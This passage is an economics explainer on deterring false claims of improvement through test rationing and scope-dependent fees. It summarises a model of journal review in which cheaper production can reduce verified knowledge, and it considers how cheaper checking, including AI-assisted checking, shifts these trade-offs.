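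However, a quota deters a false claim only if the sender has something better to submit. An agent that uses its last slot on a useless change gives up about $800 if it also has a useful one, and nothing if it doesn't. A quota on reports also doesn't limit how many analyses an agent runs before each report. The team lead would do better to ration tests on new data. An agent with two of these tests and only useless changes averages 0.1 false passes, however many private analyses it ran. The limit has to apply to each user rather than each account, because otherwise a user with 50 accounts would have 100 tests.

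### When reviewers' time is scarce

Someone still has to check submitted claims. *The Verification Bottleneck* models a journal whose reviewers volunteer their time. Researchers know the quality of their own work and choose its scope, roughly how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and announces how deeply reviewers will examine submissions of each scope. The editor tries to maximize verified knowledge, meaning the expected value of the contributions that review establishes. Reviewers offer more time when each hour of their work produces more verified knowledge.

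Researchers benefit from having their work verified, so weaker researchers would like the review meant for stronger ones. They settle for their own only if

extra value of the other review ≤ extra cost of producing the scope it requires

Cheaper production lowers the right-hand side. Suppose getting the review meant for stronger researchers is worth an extra $300 to a weaker researcher, and each additional page costs that researcher $30 to produce. Requiring ten extra pages is then enough to separate the two groups. If a page costs $3, the editor has to require 100 extra pages, and if it costs 30 cents, 1,000. A reviewer who checks 20 pages an hour would need 50 hours to check 1,000 extra pages, compared with half an hour for ten. The paper proves that if the editor tries to preserve a fixed difference of this kind, the reviewing time grows without limit as production gets cheaper.

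The editor can save time by examining strong work less and weak work more, or by treating both alike. Either way, less reviewer time goes to the work where it would establish the most. The main theorem is that once production is cheap enough, making it cheaper still never increases verified knowledge or the time reviewers offer, and can reduce both. The decline stops if the editor eventually gives everyone the same review. It continues indefinitely under an extra condition that ensures a large scope with lighter review saves the most reviewer time on the strongest work.

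Reviewers make the loss worse by withdrawing. In one version of the model, where 1% more reviewing time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, their withdrawal makes a small initial loss a third larger.

The decline in verified knowledge comes from the loss of a signal, not from a flood of submissions, since the number of researchers is fixed in this model. If the editor could see quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce verified knowledge. Society may still be better off overall, because the research costs less.

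A charge can replace the lost signal if it depends on scope. A flat fee doesn't separate stronger researchers from weaker ones, because a weaker researcher pays it whichever review they choose. An additional fee of just over $300 for the larger scope would deter weaker researchers without requiring extra pages, provided the review is worth more than that to a stronger researcher. In practice, journal fees are usually flat. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143. The paper also considers letting researchers buy reviewers' time at a market price. Cheaper production would then always increase total welfare, but paying by the hour does not reward careful reviewing.

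#### If checking also becomes cheap

If AI lets the reviewer in the example check ten times as many pages an hour, 100 extra pages again take half an hour, because only the ratio between the effort of producing a page and the effort of checking it matters there. In general, easier checking lets the same reviewers establish more, and the paper proves that they also offer at least as much time as before. Software can do much of the checking of code, calculations and formal proofs, though experts still have to judge whether a result is new and important. To identify the stronger researchers, the editor still needs an early sign of quality that authors can't manipulate, and such a sign becomes more valuable as production gets easier.

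Cheap checking also lets the team lead charge less. If she can afford several independent tests on new data, far fewer useless changes pass, so a much smaller charge is enough to discourage submitting them.

| Tests on new data | Passes needed | Charge that deters a useless change when $1,000 is at stake | Largest ratio between stakes that one charge can cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | $50 | 16 |
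| 3 | 2 | $7.25 | 124 |
| 5 | 3 | $1.16 | 813 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 cents | about 15,600 |

With five tests, an honest agent with only a few dollars at stake can afford the same charge that deters a dishonest one with $1,000 at stake. These figures apply to agents that know whether their change helps. When agents are unsure, guaranteeing a posterior of 0.8 requires a charge five times as high, which is still less than $6 with five tests. As with pooled trials, more tests would not remove a flaw they all share, so if they share one, the charge could not fall as far.
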